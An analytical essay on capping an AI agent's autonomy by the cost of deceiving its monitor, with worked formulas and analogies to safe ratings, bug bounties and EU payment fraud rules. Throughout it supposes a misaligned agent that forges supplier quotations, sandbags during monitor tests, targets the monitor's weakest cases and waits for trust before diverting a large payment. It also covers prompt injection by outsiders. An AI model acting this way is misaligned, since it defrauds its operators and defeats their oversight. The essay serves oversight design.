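# Scaling AI agent autonomy to the cost of deceiving its overseers

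## The rule and the arithmetic behind it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as spending money or running code, rather than only answering questions. Every organisation that uses one has to decide how much it may do before someone checks it. One rule is that no more should be at stake than it would cost to fool whoever checks the agent. Insurers of safes, payment regulators and blockchain designers use similar limits, and economists have studied the underlying reasoning since the 1960s. The rule is less settled for AI agents. Applying it requires figures that an organisation would want before the agent starts work but can't simply look up.

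### A purchasing agent and its monitor

Consider a company whose agent buys spare parts. The agent compares suppliers, picks one and writes the order. Before the order goes out, a second program checks the price against earlier invoices, looks the supplier up in a register and stops the order if anything seems wrong. The company wants to know how large an order the agent may place without a manager's signature.

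The overseer is the person or organisation that answers for the agent and can block or reverse its actions, here the purchasing manager. The monitor is the person, program or AI model that checks the agent's actions for the overseer, here the second program. The stakes are the most the company can lose through the actions it allows the agent to take. For a single order to a fraudulent supplier, the stakes are the full price, since the goods never arrive.

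*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines autonomy as how independently an agent acts without human intervention. This ranges from pausing often for approval to deciding and executing alone. To use autonomy in a calculation, we need quantities that are easier to count: the size of the actions the agent may take alone, how many it may take between checks, and how far the overseer can undo them afterwards.

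An order that the company can cancel within a week risks less than a bank transfer of the same amount. In the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) therefore argue for stricter limits on financial trades, database deletions and outgoing emails than on drafts. They treat delegation as handing over authority and responsibility along with the task. They also sort tasks by how hard the result is to check. A mathematical proof is easy to verify, while open-ended research requires either expensive supervision or a lot of trust.

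Existing proposals mostly specify the form of the limit but not its value. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a bank lets its agent carry out small reversible acts alone, reviews a middle group afterwards, requires human approval above a monetary threshold and forbids the agent some acts altogether. The thresholds have not yet been calibrated. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), on software development, describes autonomy as a "budgeted privilege" that an organisation rations by money, risk and the attention its staff can spare. Both approaches would be sensible for a purchasing department, but neither estimates what it would take to get a bad order past the check.

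### The incentive limit

Suppose the agent is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims that differ from those of the people it works for. It can send an order to a sham supplier and so divert the money. Four quantities decide whether that pays:

- G, the agent's gain if the monitor misses the order.
- c, the deception cost: what it takes, in money, time, computation or forgone reward, to get a harmful action past the monitor. A convincing forged quotation might cost $200.
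- p, the detection probability: the chance that the monitor catches a given harmful action in time to stop it.
- F, the penalty: whatever the agent loses when the monitor catches it.

The agent pays c in either case. With probability 1 − p the order goes through and the agent gains G. With probability p the monitor stops the order, so the agent gains nothing and loses F. On average the attempt brings in

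(1 − p)G − pF − c.

Deceiving the monitor does not pay as long as this is zero or less, which means

G ≤ (c + pF)/(1 − p).

The right-hand side is the incentive limit, the largest gain at which deceiving the monitor is still not worthwhile. With no penalty and a monitor that catches nine in ten bad orders, the limit is 200/0.1, or $2,000. A penalty of $5,000 raises it to (200 + 4,500)/0.1, or $47,000.

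| Detection probability | Limit with no penalty | Limit with a $5,000 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $400 | $5,400 |
| 0.90 | $2,000 | $47,000 |
| 0.98 | $10,000 | $255,000 |
| 0.99 | $20,000 | $515,000 |

The plain rule, that stakes should be no higher than the deception cost, is the special case in which p and F are both zero. It would limit the agent to stakes of $200. Any higher limit depends on trusting the monitor or the penalty.

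The limit doubles when the detection rate rises from 98% to 99%, because the divisor is the chance of a miss. That chance is also the number the overseer knows least well. An error in the deception cost matters far less once there is a penalty. With a detection rate of p = 0.9 and a penalty of F = $5,000, raising the deception cost c from $200 to $400 moves the limit from $47,000 to $49,000. If c stays at $200 but the monitor misses two bad orders in ten instead of one, the limit drops to $21,000. Without a penalty, getting either number wrong by a factor of two changes the limit by a factor of two, but the overseer is much more likely to be that wrong about a 1% chance than about the price of a forgery.

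Small chances also take many trials to estimate. To be 95% confident that a monitor misses no more than one bad order in a hundred, a tester needs about 300 trial orders with no misses. For one in a thousand, the tester needs about 3,000. The trial orders have to resemble those the agent would attempt. A misaligned agent has an incentive to pick the kind of order that the monitor handles worst, so p in the formula should be the value for that kind of order, not the average over all orders. The agent may also deliberately do worse in the trial than it could, which researchers call sandbagging.

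When the monitor checks only a sample, p can be low. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an auditor who inspects 8 of a firm's 20 controls and spots a deficiency in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of catching any given deficiency in one audit is then 8/20 × 0.8, or 0.32. A purchasing agent facing that detection rate, with no penalty, would have an incentive limit of $294. Three annual audits raise the auditor's chance to 0.686, but that figure cannot be used as p in the formula because an audit in the third year cannot stop an order from the first.

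Treating c and p as separate numbers is a simplification, because an agent that spends more on deception will usually be harder to catch. Suppose the agent can spend $200 on a forged quotation, which the monitor catches 90% of the time, or $800 on a forged quotation, a website and a delivery record, which the monitor catches 50% of the time. With no penalty for being caught, the $200 attempt is profitable only if success is worth more than $2,000 to the agent, while the $800 attempt is profitable above $1,600. The correct limit is the lowest break-even value across all the amounts the agent could spend, and a tester who stops at the first attack will set it too high.

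The number of unchecked actions also affects the limit. Suppose the agent spends its $200 once, on a false supplier history, and uses it for ten orders. If the monitor judges each order independently and the agent carries on after every refusal, one order gets through on average, so deception pays once each order exceeds $200. Shutting the agent off at the first refusal raises the limit to $1,800 per order. This doesn't help if the monitor judges all ten orders the same way, because there is then a one in ten chance that they all pass, and the limit is again $200 each. An overseer who does not know which case applies should apply the $2,000 limit to the orders' combined value.

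Another problem is that the formula caps G, the agent's gain, while the overseer cares about the company's loss. The two are equal when an agent diverts a payment, but an agent that orders the wrong brake parts may gain very little while the company loses a customer. If an agent's aims include the damage itself, its gain may be impossible to estimate.

### The exposure limit

The incentive limit presumes an agent that weighs costs against gains, and whether any penalty can deter an AI system is disputed. The cautious assumption is that the agent attempts the harmful action at every opportunity, whatever it costs. Deception cost and penalty then drop out of the calculation. With stakes of S the expected loss is (1 − p)S, and if the overseer tolerates an expected loss of R,

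S ≤ R/(1 − p).

This is an exposure limit, which caps the loss regardless of the agent's goals. With R = $1,000 and p = 0.9, the agent may place an order of up to $10,000.

Either limit can be the lower one. At p = 0.9 and with no penalty, the incentive limit is $2,000, well below the exposure limit. With a $5,000 penalty it is $47,000, far above the exposure limit. If an overseer relies on that penalty and it doesn't deter the agent, the expected loss on a $47,000 order is $4,700, rather than the zero the overseer had calculated. When the company loses what the agent gains, the expected loss from an undeterred agent at the incentive limit is always c + pF. The lower limit is therefore the one to use unless there is good evidence that the agent responds to penalties.

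R is an average, so the one bad order in ten still costs the full $10,000. A company that could not survive that loss needs a lower ceiling, even if the average is acceptable. R also has to cover a fixed period. If it is a monthly budget and the agent places 50 orders a month, the $10,000 ceiling applies to all 50 together, or $200 each.

The exposure limit still depends on p, which is hard to measure because misses are rare. An overseer with no confidence in the monitor can set p to zero, which leaves S ≤ R. A prepaid card with $1,000 on it enforces this version as long as the agent has no other way to pay. This version requires no estimate of the monitor's reliability or the agent's motives, but it allows the company only a tenth of the business that a reliable 90% monitor would.

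### Three costs that are easily confused

People discussing AI oversight often mention cost without saying whose cost they mean. It could be the overseer's cost of checking, a misaligned agent's cost of deceiving, or an outsider's cost of deceiving the company through an agent that has no bad aims.

Economists have paid most attention to the cost of checking. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) compare it with the cost of automating a task. Computing power and accumulated knowledge steeply lower the cost of automation, while verification stays expensive because it depends on human time and experience. A growing share of work falls into what they call the runaway risk zone, where tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. In that zone, it becomes rational for an individual firm to deploy unverified agents, because the firm keeps the gain while the rest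 of the economy bears part of the risk. They also argue from the model that chat, images and short pieces of code caught on first because people can check such output in seconds. The model is theoretical and gives no measured detection rates. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for markets of AI agents on a blockchain, gives a worked example of the time checking can take. Fifty small services with three links each make 150 links to inspect. At five minutes a link, the inspection takes 12.5 hours, longer than most of the jobs it is supposed to check.

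The cost of checking does not appear in either limit, but it determines how high a p the overseer can afford. Half an hour of the manager's time may be worth spending on a $10,000 order but is wasted on a $50 one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore uses the ratio of possible harm to review cost to set the point of human approval. But an expensive check is not necessarily hard to fool. If the forged quotation looks perfect, the deception cost stays at $200 however long the manager examines it.

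That $200 is the agent's own cost, c in the formula. For an AI agent, part of it is computation and part is forgone reward, since an agent that puts effort into a disguise completes fewer real orders. If Catalini and colleagues are right about the falling cost of automated work, the cost of automated forgery should fall too. A limit that was correct when the company set it would then become too generous.

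In a prompt injection, an outside attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a supplier's web page, and the agent follows them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) plots developer-reported success rates for ten attempts at such attacks on each major model released between May 2024 and August 2025. The rates fell over that period but remained relatively high. Outsiders are dangerous because they can keep trying. If a monitor has a 90% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 65%. If the ten attempts cost $200 in total, the attacker profits on average when succeeding at least once is worth more than about $307. The attacker loses nothing when the overseer switches the agent off, so a penalty on the agent does not raise this threshold. A company has to do this separate calculation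 for outside attackers even if it is satisfied with its agent's intentions.

### Where the reasoning comes from

The deterrence half of the formula comes from the economics of crime. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds that of using the same time and resources elsewhere. The expected utility of the offence is pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment and p is the probability of conviction. Y appears in both terms, so the offender keeps the proceeds even when convicted.

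If the purchasing agent kept the money after the monitor caught it, deception would be unprofitable only when G ≤ c + pF. With c = $200, F = $5,000 and p = 0.9, the limit would be $4,700, a tenth of the $47,000 in the table. The table's limit is higher because it is divided by 1 − p, which assumes that the monitor stops the order and does not merely report it. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), which deals with false reports in supply chains, gives the condition for each case. The penalty has to exceed the gain times (1 − p)/p if detection reverses the gain, and the gain divided by p if the liar keeps it. The first condition is the incentive limit with a deception cost of zero.

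Becker also concluded that for offenders who are indifferent to risk, only the product of p and f matters, so society can save on police by catching few people and punishing them very hard. This does not hold for a monitor that blocks harmful orders. Halving p to 0.45 and doubling the penalty to $10,000 lowers the incentive limit from $47,000 to about $8,500, because more bad orders go through. Heavy penalties may also reduce checking. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies an inspection game to AI oversight, in which a larger penalty makes the auditor check less often in equilibrium. If so, an overseer who raises F but keeps using the old p would overstate the limit.

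The idea of a deception cost comes from a separate source, contract theory. In *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification*, Lacker and Weinberg (1989) studied two parties, one of whom has an uncertain income and can, at a cost, falsify what the other sees of it. They looked for contracts that leave no reason to falsify. For a broad class of falsification costs, the payment under the best such contract is flat over the lowest incomes and then rises by less than a dollar for each extra dollar of income. Because the payment depends only weakly on reported income, there is little to gain by falsifying it. A ceiling on orders similarly limits what a successful lie can gain. Lacker and Weinberg also found that the best contract overall may involve some falsification. An overseer might likewise accept a little fraud if the limit that would prevent it would also prevent most of the useful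 purchases.

Researchers in AI control assume that a model may be acting against its operators and ask whether the safeguards would still hold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes several tools, including monitors that read a model's inputs, outputs and written reasoning, people who can override its decisions, and sandboxes, which keep an agent from acting directly on the outside world. All have known weaknesses. For example, people tend to trust automated systems more than they should, and a model that developers train to produce harmless-looking reasoning can learn to mislead. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement by AI researchers from many countries, treats systems that may actively undermine control as a research problem separate from ordinary monitoring. It includes attempts to quantify the probability that several safeguards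 will jointly succeed. A trustworthy estimate of that probability would give an overseer the p that both limits require.

No standard statement of the full rule exists for AI agents. *AgentCity* contains the nearest published condition, in which an agent deposits collateral and forfeits part of it when caught cheating. The collateral must exceed the expected profit from cheating divided by the product of the detection probability and the share forfeited. For a $100,000 job, with a detection probability of 0.805 and 33% of the collateral at risk, the agent must deposit about $376,000. The detection probability is an assumption, based on three reviewers who each catch half of all manipulations and a 12% chance that any one of them would collude. If the honest reviewers all make the same mistakes, it falls to 0.48 and the required collateral rises to about $631,000. No amount of collateral is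 enough for attacks that no reviewer can detect. The condition also leaves out the possibility that detection stops the action and cancels the profit, which would reduce the original requirement to roughly $73,000.

Other recent work supplies parts of the rule. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) ties an agent's budget ceiling to the level of robustness it reached in an audit, but does not specify how to enforce the ceiling. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) derives optimal caps on an AI's actions, which can represent spending limits.

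The deterrence conditions in *AgentCity* and *ECO/CPO-DAG* have no term for the cost of deception. The omission hardly matters for an agent with a large deposit to lose, as the $47,000 example showed. But when an agent has nothing to forfeit (F = 0), those conditions provide no deterrence, and the incentive limit is just c/(1 − p), the cost of fooling the monitor divided by the chance that the deception succeeds.

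## Safes: insured cash set by tested resistance to attack

The safe trade has long used a version of this rule. It has standardised its burglary tests for nearly a century, according to the European Security Systems Association's *Classification concepts in Burglary Standardization* (2020). A laboratory has skilled people break into a sample of a new safe model and scores how hard it was. The score determines the model's grade. Insurers use the grade to set how much overnight cash they will cover, so the buyer knows the limit before putting any money in the safe.

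### From minutes of attack to a grade

The European standard, EN 1143-1, counts in resistance units (RU). Each tool that the testers may use carries two numbers. Its basic value, in RU, reflects the trouble of obtaining the tool, bringing it to the site and knowing how to use it. Its coefficient, in RU per minute, reflects noise, smoke and anything else that makes it likelier that somebody notices the burglary. One RU is the resistance a safe offers to one minute's work with a tool of coefficient 1 and basic value 0. Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014), which reprints the 2012 edition in full, gives the score for one attack as

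V = kT + B,

where T is the working time in minutes, k is the highest coefficient among the tools and B is the sum of their basic values. If a team works for nine minutes with tools whose highest coefficient is 10 and whose basic values add up to 30, the attack scores 120 RU.

In the purchasing example's terms, B is part of the deception cost, which the burglar incurs again with each attack. The coefficient stands in for the detection probability, so ten minutes with the loudest permitted tools score the same as thirty minutes with the quietest.

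The testers study the construction drawings, may try things out beforehand and must choose the attack they expect to give the lowest score. Working time counts roughly only while a tool is touching the safe. In one test they have to make a hand-sized opening, and in another they have to make a much larger one or open the door. For grade III, iTeh Standards' *Secure storage units* (2012) requires 80 RU for the small opening and 120 for the large one. Coefficients for safes run from 5 RU per minute for quiet tools to 15 for loud ones, so a safe that only just reaches grade III holds out for at most 24 minutes of working time against quiet tools and eight against loud ones.

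American ratings include the test time in minutes. The current edition of the standard, Underwriters Laboratories' *Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), defines classes such as TL-15, in which testers attack the door and front face. The other walls of a TL-15 safe must be made of material equivalent to at least an inch of steel. In the TL-30 test, according to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, two testers have 30 minutes of net working time to get inside. The TL-15 test is nearly identical but lasts 15 minutes.

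A rating in minutes is easier to understand than the European score and easier to compare with the time a guard needs to arrive. ESSA objects that such a rating treats a minute with a screwdriver like a minute with a heavy tool that may set off the alarm. In the American standard for cash-machine safes, levels 1 and 2 both mean 15 minutes, yet ESSA estimates that level 2 is at least four times as secure, because the testers have a different set of tools. The objection is sound, although ESSA has a stake in the comparison because it certifies safes to the European standard under its own mark. ESSA admits that the committee's choice of coefficients and basic values for the European score is partly subjective.

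### What a grade is worth in cash

*Secure Safes & Standards*, an information sheet issued by the Irish police, the Garda Síochána, in January 2018, lists the sums recommended by the Irish Safes Ratings Group. For Germany and Austria, *Security Classes & Insurance Rates* (2025), a sheet from the safe maker Wertheim, gives non-binding sums for commercial customers and doesn't separate cash from other valuables. The Dutch figures come from *Burglary resistant safes*, an undated flyer from the Vereniging Geld- en Waardeberging, and the British figures from *Should you choose a digital or key-operated safe?*, a consumer guide from Which? Trusted Traders.

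| Grade | RU for the large opening | Ireland, no alarm (2018) | Ireland, monitored alarm (2018) | Germany and Austria, no alarm (2025) | Netherlands (undated) | UK (undated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | €3,750 | €7,500 | – | €7,000 | £6,000 |
| I | 50 | €6,250 | €12,500 | €20,000 | €10,000 | £10,000 |
| II | 80 | €12,500 | €25,000 | €50,000 | €25,000 | £17,500 |
| III | 120 | €12,500 | €50,000 | €100,000 | €45,000 | £35,000 |
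| IV | 180 | €12,500 | €90,000 | €150,000 | €75,000 | £60,000 |
| V | 270 | €12,500 | €150,000 | €250,000 | €125,000 | £100,000 |
| VI | 400 | €12,500 | €200,000 | – | €250,000 | £150,000 |

Certified Safes Ireland's *Frequently asked questions* page still listed the same Irish figures with an alarm in June 2020. All these sums are starting points, and an insurer may agree to more or less after looking at the premises.

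The laboratory measures a safe's resistance, but insurers judge how much cash that resistance justifies covering. In a building without an alarm, the same grade III safe is insured for up to €12,500 in Ireland, €45,000 in the Netherlands and €100,000 in Germany. The limits don't match the cost of a burglary either. Half an hour of two skilled people's time, plus their tools, costs far less than €50,000. If insurers applied the plain rule that the stakes should be no higher than the cost of the attack, they would cover far less. The rest of the limit must come from the chance that somebody interrupts the burglar, the threat of prison and the insurer's ability to spread an occasional loss over many policies.

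The limit for jewellery is five times as high as for cash in Ireland and twice as high in the Netherlands. The lists give no reason for this, but a thief can spend cash at face value and has to sell jewellery at a steep discount. The insurers seem to base their limits on the burglar's gain as well as their own loss, as in the incentive limit.

### A shop with €40,000 overnight

An Irish shop that keeps €40,000 in cash overnight needs a grade III safe and a monitored alarm, which together raise the insurance limit to €50,000. With the alarm and a grade II safe, the limit is €25,000. Without the alarm, no safe in the table is enough, because the Irish limit stays at €12,500 from grade II to grade VI.

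The flat column makes sense because a burglar in an empty building with no alarm has until morning, so a safe that takes an hour to open is hardly better than one that takes twenty minutes. If an alarm brings a guard 20 minutes after the signal, a safe that holds for 24 minutes instead of 16 keeps its contents. The extra resistance is valuable only in combination with the alarm, and the Irish sums reflect this. The alarm doubles the limit for a grade II safe, quadruples it for grade III and multiplies it by 16 for grade VI. The European standard requires every safe from grade III upwards to have a cable hole for an alarm or a preparation for connecting one.

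German and Austrian insurers treat the alarm differently. In Wertheim's sheet, an alarm doubles the insured sum at every grade that has one listed. That would be reasonable if neighbours or passers-by were likely to notice a long, noisy attack even without an alarm. The Dutch association assumes an uninhabited, unguarded building in a town and still arrives at €45,000 for grade III, so a Dutch shop could keep its €40,000 in the same safe without an alarm. In the United States, *Why you may need a high security safe and monitored alarm system*, from the insurer Chubb, recommends that jewellery owners combine a safe rated for at least 30 minutes with a centrally monitored alarm.

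For the purchasing agent, the guard's arrival corresponds to the moment when the overseer can still stop a payment. A monitor that delays a fraudulent order by two days is very useful if someone reviews orders every evening, but has little use if reviews are quarterly.

### Why the test can come before the sale

A safe in a shop has the same design and wall thickness as the sample that the testers destroyed, provided that the manufacturer keeps to the design and the owner doesn't alter the safe. Certified Safes Ireland points out that dealers sometimes cut a hole in a certified safe to add a deposit tube, which voids the certificate. The Irish police also treat the certificate as invalid if the safe isn't anchored correctly.

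The testers resemble real burglars closely enough, and where they differ, they are better at breaking in. According to ESSA, laboratories are several times faster than burglars because they practise regularly, have the drawings and can try more than once, so the tests give a cautious estimate of a safe's resistance. The testers also want to get in. An overseer who asks the AI agent itself to try to fool the monitor cannot count on the same effort, because the agent may be sandbagging.

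A burglar who has opened one grade III safe still has to carry the tools to the next one, make the same noise and run the same risk. Knowledge of how to open a safe does carry over to some extent. Until the 1980s, German standards prescribed how to build a safe but did not include an attack test, and ESSA notes that a burglar who could open one manufacturer's safes could open all the others in a similar way.

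A burglar who opens a safe containing €40,000 can take at most €40,000, even if the safe's resistance grade is wrong. The owner can lower that limit by depositing cash at the bank more often.

The grade covers only the attacks in the test. Testers are not allowed to pick or manipulate the lock, which has a separate standard. The Irish police warn that an intruder can open a mechanical lock without leaving a trace, and they recommend a certified digital one.

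The grade also depends on who did the testing. *How Safe Is a Safe?*, a safe specialist's talk to British insurance surveyors from about 2011 (Mike Palmer Consultancy), describes how makers competed to build the cheapest safe that would pass. A Swedish laboratory then retested two certified safes. The one certified as grade III was at most grade I, and the one certified as grade V was at most grade II. The laboratory had no drawings, so the true grades may have been lower still. At the Irish rates with an alarm, a grade I safe qualifies for €12,500 of cover and a grade III safe for €50,000. Only two safes were tested, and the trade association of established makers that circulated the result had requested the test, along with two certification bodies. Aviva still acted on the result, telling its surveyors to take two grades off any safe of grade II or above, and one grade off the lower ones,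 unless a laboratory from a recognised European group had tested it.

### How a grade goes out of date

Attack tools improve after a safe is installed, but the safe and its label stay the same. EN 1143-1 dates from 1997, and since 2012 it has been revised about every seven years. The contents list in iTeh Standards' *Secure storage units* (2019) includes an additional designation, T2, that the 2012 edition lacked. The latest draft, DIN's *Wertbehältnisse* (2026), was open for public comment until 30 September 2026 and adds another optional designation with its own test. BSI's *NWIP for the Revision of EN 1143-1:2019 Secure storage units* attributes this addition to a newer type of attack that has become more common. It is not yet the main type, but the committee wants a test ready before it spreads. An older safe can still carry a valid-looking grade III label, but that label doesn't show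 whether the safe resists the newer attack.

Revising the tool coefficients can also hide a loss of protection. *Technische Kommentare* (2024), from the German certifier VdS, explains that in special cases the coefficient also reflects how powerful the tool is. Suppose a new tool cuts the working time from twelve minutes to six. With a coefficient of 10, and leaving basic values aside, the score would fall from 120 RU to 60 and the safe would drop from grade III to grade I. If the committee gave the more powerful tool a coefficient of 20, the score would stay at 120 and the safe would keep its grade, but the guard would have only half as long to arrive.

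The insured sums also change slowly. Standards Malaysia printed the British ratings in euros in 2014, and all seven match the pound figures from Which? Trusted Traders at about €1.46 to the pound. The British limits apparently stayed the same between the two lists, despite any changes in tools or prices.

### A market price for breaking software

Software has no table of tools and coefficients, but *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposes measuring its strength in money. A program's cost to break is roughly the market price at which someone will find and sell the next flaw in it. The maker can find this price by offering a reward and raising it until someone comes forward with a flaw. If a tester sells a flaw for $20,000, an attacker could probably have bought one for about the same, so the program should not protect anything worth more than that to an attacker.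 The price covers skill and equipment as well as time, and an overseer can compare it directly with the stakes.

This comparison needs more care for software than for a safe, because one flaw opens every copy of the program. If 1,000 shops each keep $500 behind the same software, the $20,000 should be compared with the total of $500,000. An update also changes the program, so the old price may then be too high or too low.

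A claimed bounty shows that finding a flaw cost no more than the reward, at least for the person who found it. An unclaimed one is much harder to interpret. If a $20,000 reward has stood for a year, finding a flaw may cost more than that. Or few capable people may have heard of the offer or trusted the maker to pay, or somebody may have found a flaw and sold it elsewhere for $50,000. Even a well-informed and honest searcher may stay away, because only the first person to report a flaw collects the money. Someone who expects nine equally able rivals has a one in ten chance of winning, and so should spend no more than $2,000 on the search.

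A maker can therefore learn little from an unclaimed bounty unless it knows how hard people tried to claim it. A laboratory that tests safes knows this because it pays its testers for their time and records every minute they spend, whether or not they get in. A company that wants to measure its purchasing monitor's resistance to attack would learn more by hiring skilled people to attack it for a fixed number of hours, as is common in tests of AI safeguards, than by posting a reward and waiting.

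## European online payments: the fraud rate sets the amount that skips a check

Criminals test the checks of payment providers (the banks and other firms that handle payments) every day, so a provider can learn how well its checks work without hiring attackers. Under EU law, a provider normally has to ask for a second proof of identity when a customer pays online. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which has applied since September 2019, lets a provider with little fraud skip that step for payments of up to €100, €250 or €500, depending on how low its fraud rate is.

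### Which payments can skip the second proof

The regulation calls the full check strong customer authentication. It combines at least two of three things: something only the customer knows (such as a password), something the customer has (such as a phone), and something the customer is (such as a fingerprint). Together they produce a single-use code that works for one amount and one payee. A thief with a stolen card number would also need the phone or the fingerprint.

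If the provider doesn't ask for the second proof, the thief only has to get past its automated screening, so the deception cost falls. This exemption, called transaction risk analysis, applies only if the provider's fraud rate is low enough, the payment is within the limit for that rate and the screening finds nothing suspicious. The screening looks for six warning signs, including unusual spending, malware and a payee in a high-risk location. A provider that qualifies may still ask for the second proof.

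| Ceiling | Highest fraud rate, cards | Expected fraud at the ceiling | Highest fraud rate, credit transfers | Expected fraud at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 13 cents | 0.015% | 1.5 cents |
| €250 | 0.06% | 15 cents | 0.01% | 2.5 cents |
| €500 | 0.01% | 5 cents | 0.005% | 2.5 cents |

Expected fraud per payment here is the ceiling multiplied by the highest permitted fraud rate. For cards, the ceiling rises fivefold from the lowest tier to the highest, but expected fraud stays between 5 and 15 cents. The table therefore works much like an exposure limit that tolerates a loss of a few cents per payment. The highest tier is the strictest, since a fraud rate of 0.03% on €500 payments would keep expected fraud at 15 cents, but the regulation caps the rate at 0.01%.

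Each provider has a single fraud rate for all its remote card payments, whatever their size. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts the technical rules, confirmed this in *Calculation of fraud rates in relation to Exemption Threshold Values (ETVs)*. A provider with a rate of 0.10% may exempt card payments up to €100 and nothing above that, even if its €200 payments have unusually little fraud. The person who asked the EBA about this had warned that this reading would make it much harder to qualify for the higher limits.

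### How a provider calculates its rate

The provider divides the total value of unauthorised or fraudulent remote card payments over 90 days by the total value of all its remote card payments in that period. It calculates a separate rate for credit transfers. Fraud counts even if the provider later recovers the money, so the rate reflects failures of the checks rather than the provider's eventual losses.

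The fraud rate covers payments made with the second proof as well as exempted ones, so it can hide a higher rate among the exempted payments. Suppose a provider exempts a fifth of its payments by value and 0.20% of that money goes to fraudsters. The other four fifths require the second proof and lose 0.02% to fraud. The overall rate is 0.056%, which qualifies the provider for the €250 ceiling. But expected fraud on an exempted €250 payment is 50 cents, more than three times what the table implies. Providers must record fraud separately for each exemption, so a supervisor who asks for the breakdown can see the difference, but the ceiling still depends on the overall rate.

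Providers also have a reason to undercount fraud, since a lower reported rate lets them spare more customers the extra step. An auditor therefore must examine the method, the risk model and the reported rates at least once a year. The auditor must come from outside the firm in the first year and at least every three years after that.

### What happens when fraud rises

A provider whose fraud rate exceeds the permitted rate must immediately tell its supervisor and explain how it will bring the rate down. If the rate stays too high for two consecutive quarters, the provider must stop using the exemption in the affected range. It can start again after one quarter at or below the permitted rate, once it has given the supervisor evidence of this.

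The amount of fraud needed to trigger this depends on the provider's size. A provider that handles €100 million of remote card payments in 90 days at a fraud rate of 0.05% has €50,000 of fraud. Another €10,000, or 40 fraudulent payments of €250, brings it to the limit for the €250 ceiling. A provider a hundred times larger, starting at the same rate, would reach the limit after 4,000 such payments. The two-quarter rule gives a provider time to fix a temporary problem, but it also allows a lasting rise in fraud to continue for about half a year before the provider has to stop using the exemption.

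That delay is tolerable if fraud changes slowly, as it does across the whole card market. According to the ECB, the euro area's central bank, fraud made up 0.036% of the value of card payments in 2019, up from 0.035% in 2017. Electronic Payments International, a trade publication, gives the ECB's later figure of 0.028% for 2021 and a peak of 0.048% in 2008. These rates include payments in shops, so they can't be compared directly with the table, and a single provider's rate can change much faster than the market's. Still, the market's highest annual rate on record was less than twice its lowest, so last quarter's fraud is a reasonable guide to this quarter's.

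The permitted rates have not changed. The European Commission wrote in the regulation's recitals that it expected the newly collected fraud data to help the EBA review them, and the regulation required that review by March 2021. The consolidated text of September 2023 still contains the original table.

The April 2026 compromise text of new EU payment rules (Council of the EU, 2026) still allows for an exemption based on fraud risk and payment size. It leaves the conditions to standards that the EBA must draft within a year of the regulation's entry into force. Those standards must also set out how to divide fraud between the customer's provider and the merchant's, which affects who qualifies. The articles on the exemption contain no amounts in euros, so the EBA could keep the three ceilings or replace them. The Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0, according to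 Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (The Portugal Brief, 2026) reports that a parliamentary committee approved the text on 1 December and that the final vote is due on 14 December. The regulation would apply 21 months after entering into force, and the current rules remain in force until then.

### What a fraud record leaves out

A safe maker can have a new model graded before selling any, but a new payment provider has no fraud rate and must run the full check until it has one, unless another exemption applies. A separate exemption covers payments of up to €30, as long as the customer's payments since the last full check total no more than €100 or number no more than five. This exemption doesn't depend on a fraud record and keeps the amounts small, as a prepaid card does for a purchasing agent.

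A single company would need many years to build a comparable record for its agent. If all orders are about the same size, it would need roughly 5,000 without fraud to be 95% confident that the fraud rate is at most 0.06%. At 50 orders a month, that would take a little over eight years. Establishing the 0.01% rate that the €500 ceiling requires would take 30,000 such orders, or 50 years.

A fraud rate also differs from the detection probability in the purchasing agent's limits, because it combines how often criminals try with how often the checks miss them. A rate of about 0.06% could mean that 0.6% of attempted payments are fraudulent and the checks stop 90% of those, or that 6% are fraudulent and the checks stop 99%. The customer's bank doesn't need to know which, as long as criminals keep trying at about the same rate, but an overseer who worries that the agent may attempt fraud on every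 order needs to know the detection probability. If the monitor stops 90% of bad orders, an agent that attempts fraud every time costs the company an average of €25 per €250 order, compared with the 15 cents in the table.

The record also depends on somebody noticing the fraud. Cardholders check their statements and report payments they didn't make, so the provider learns of fraud that its own screening missed. But when a company's agent overpays a real supplier by 5% in return for some favour, the company receives the goods and an invoice that matches the order, so nobody complains and the overpayment never enters the record.

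### An agent that waits for a higher ceiling

Past fraud predicts future fraud because many criminals act independently and few gain by holding back. A thief who leaves a stolen card unused this quarter might help the provider reach the €500 ceiling. But all the other thieves would benefit too, and the card might be blocked by then. So each thief tries to use stolen cards now, and the provider's fraud record reflects what thieves can do.

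A purchasing agent is in a different position, because its own good behaviour raises its ceiling. If it is misaligned and patient, it can place honest orders until the company trusts it with large ones, then divert the largest payment it can. Until then, its record is identical to an honest agent's. Suppose the company starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that the agent is misaligned. If a misaligned agent would attempt fraud on a random 1% of its orders, and the company would always find out, 300 clean orders reduce that chance to about 0.05%. If a misaligned agent would wait, the chance is still 1% after 300 or even 30,000 clean orders.

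Running the same agent in many companies does not solve this, because a thousand copies of one AI model may share the same aims and plan, and could all misbehave for the first time in the same week. The fraud that a payment provider's customers face comes from thousands of separate criminals.

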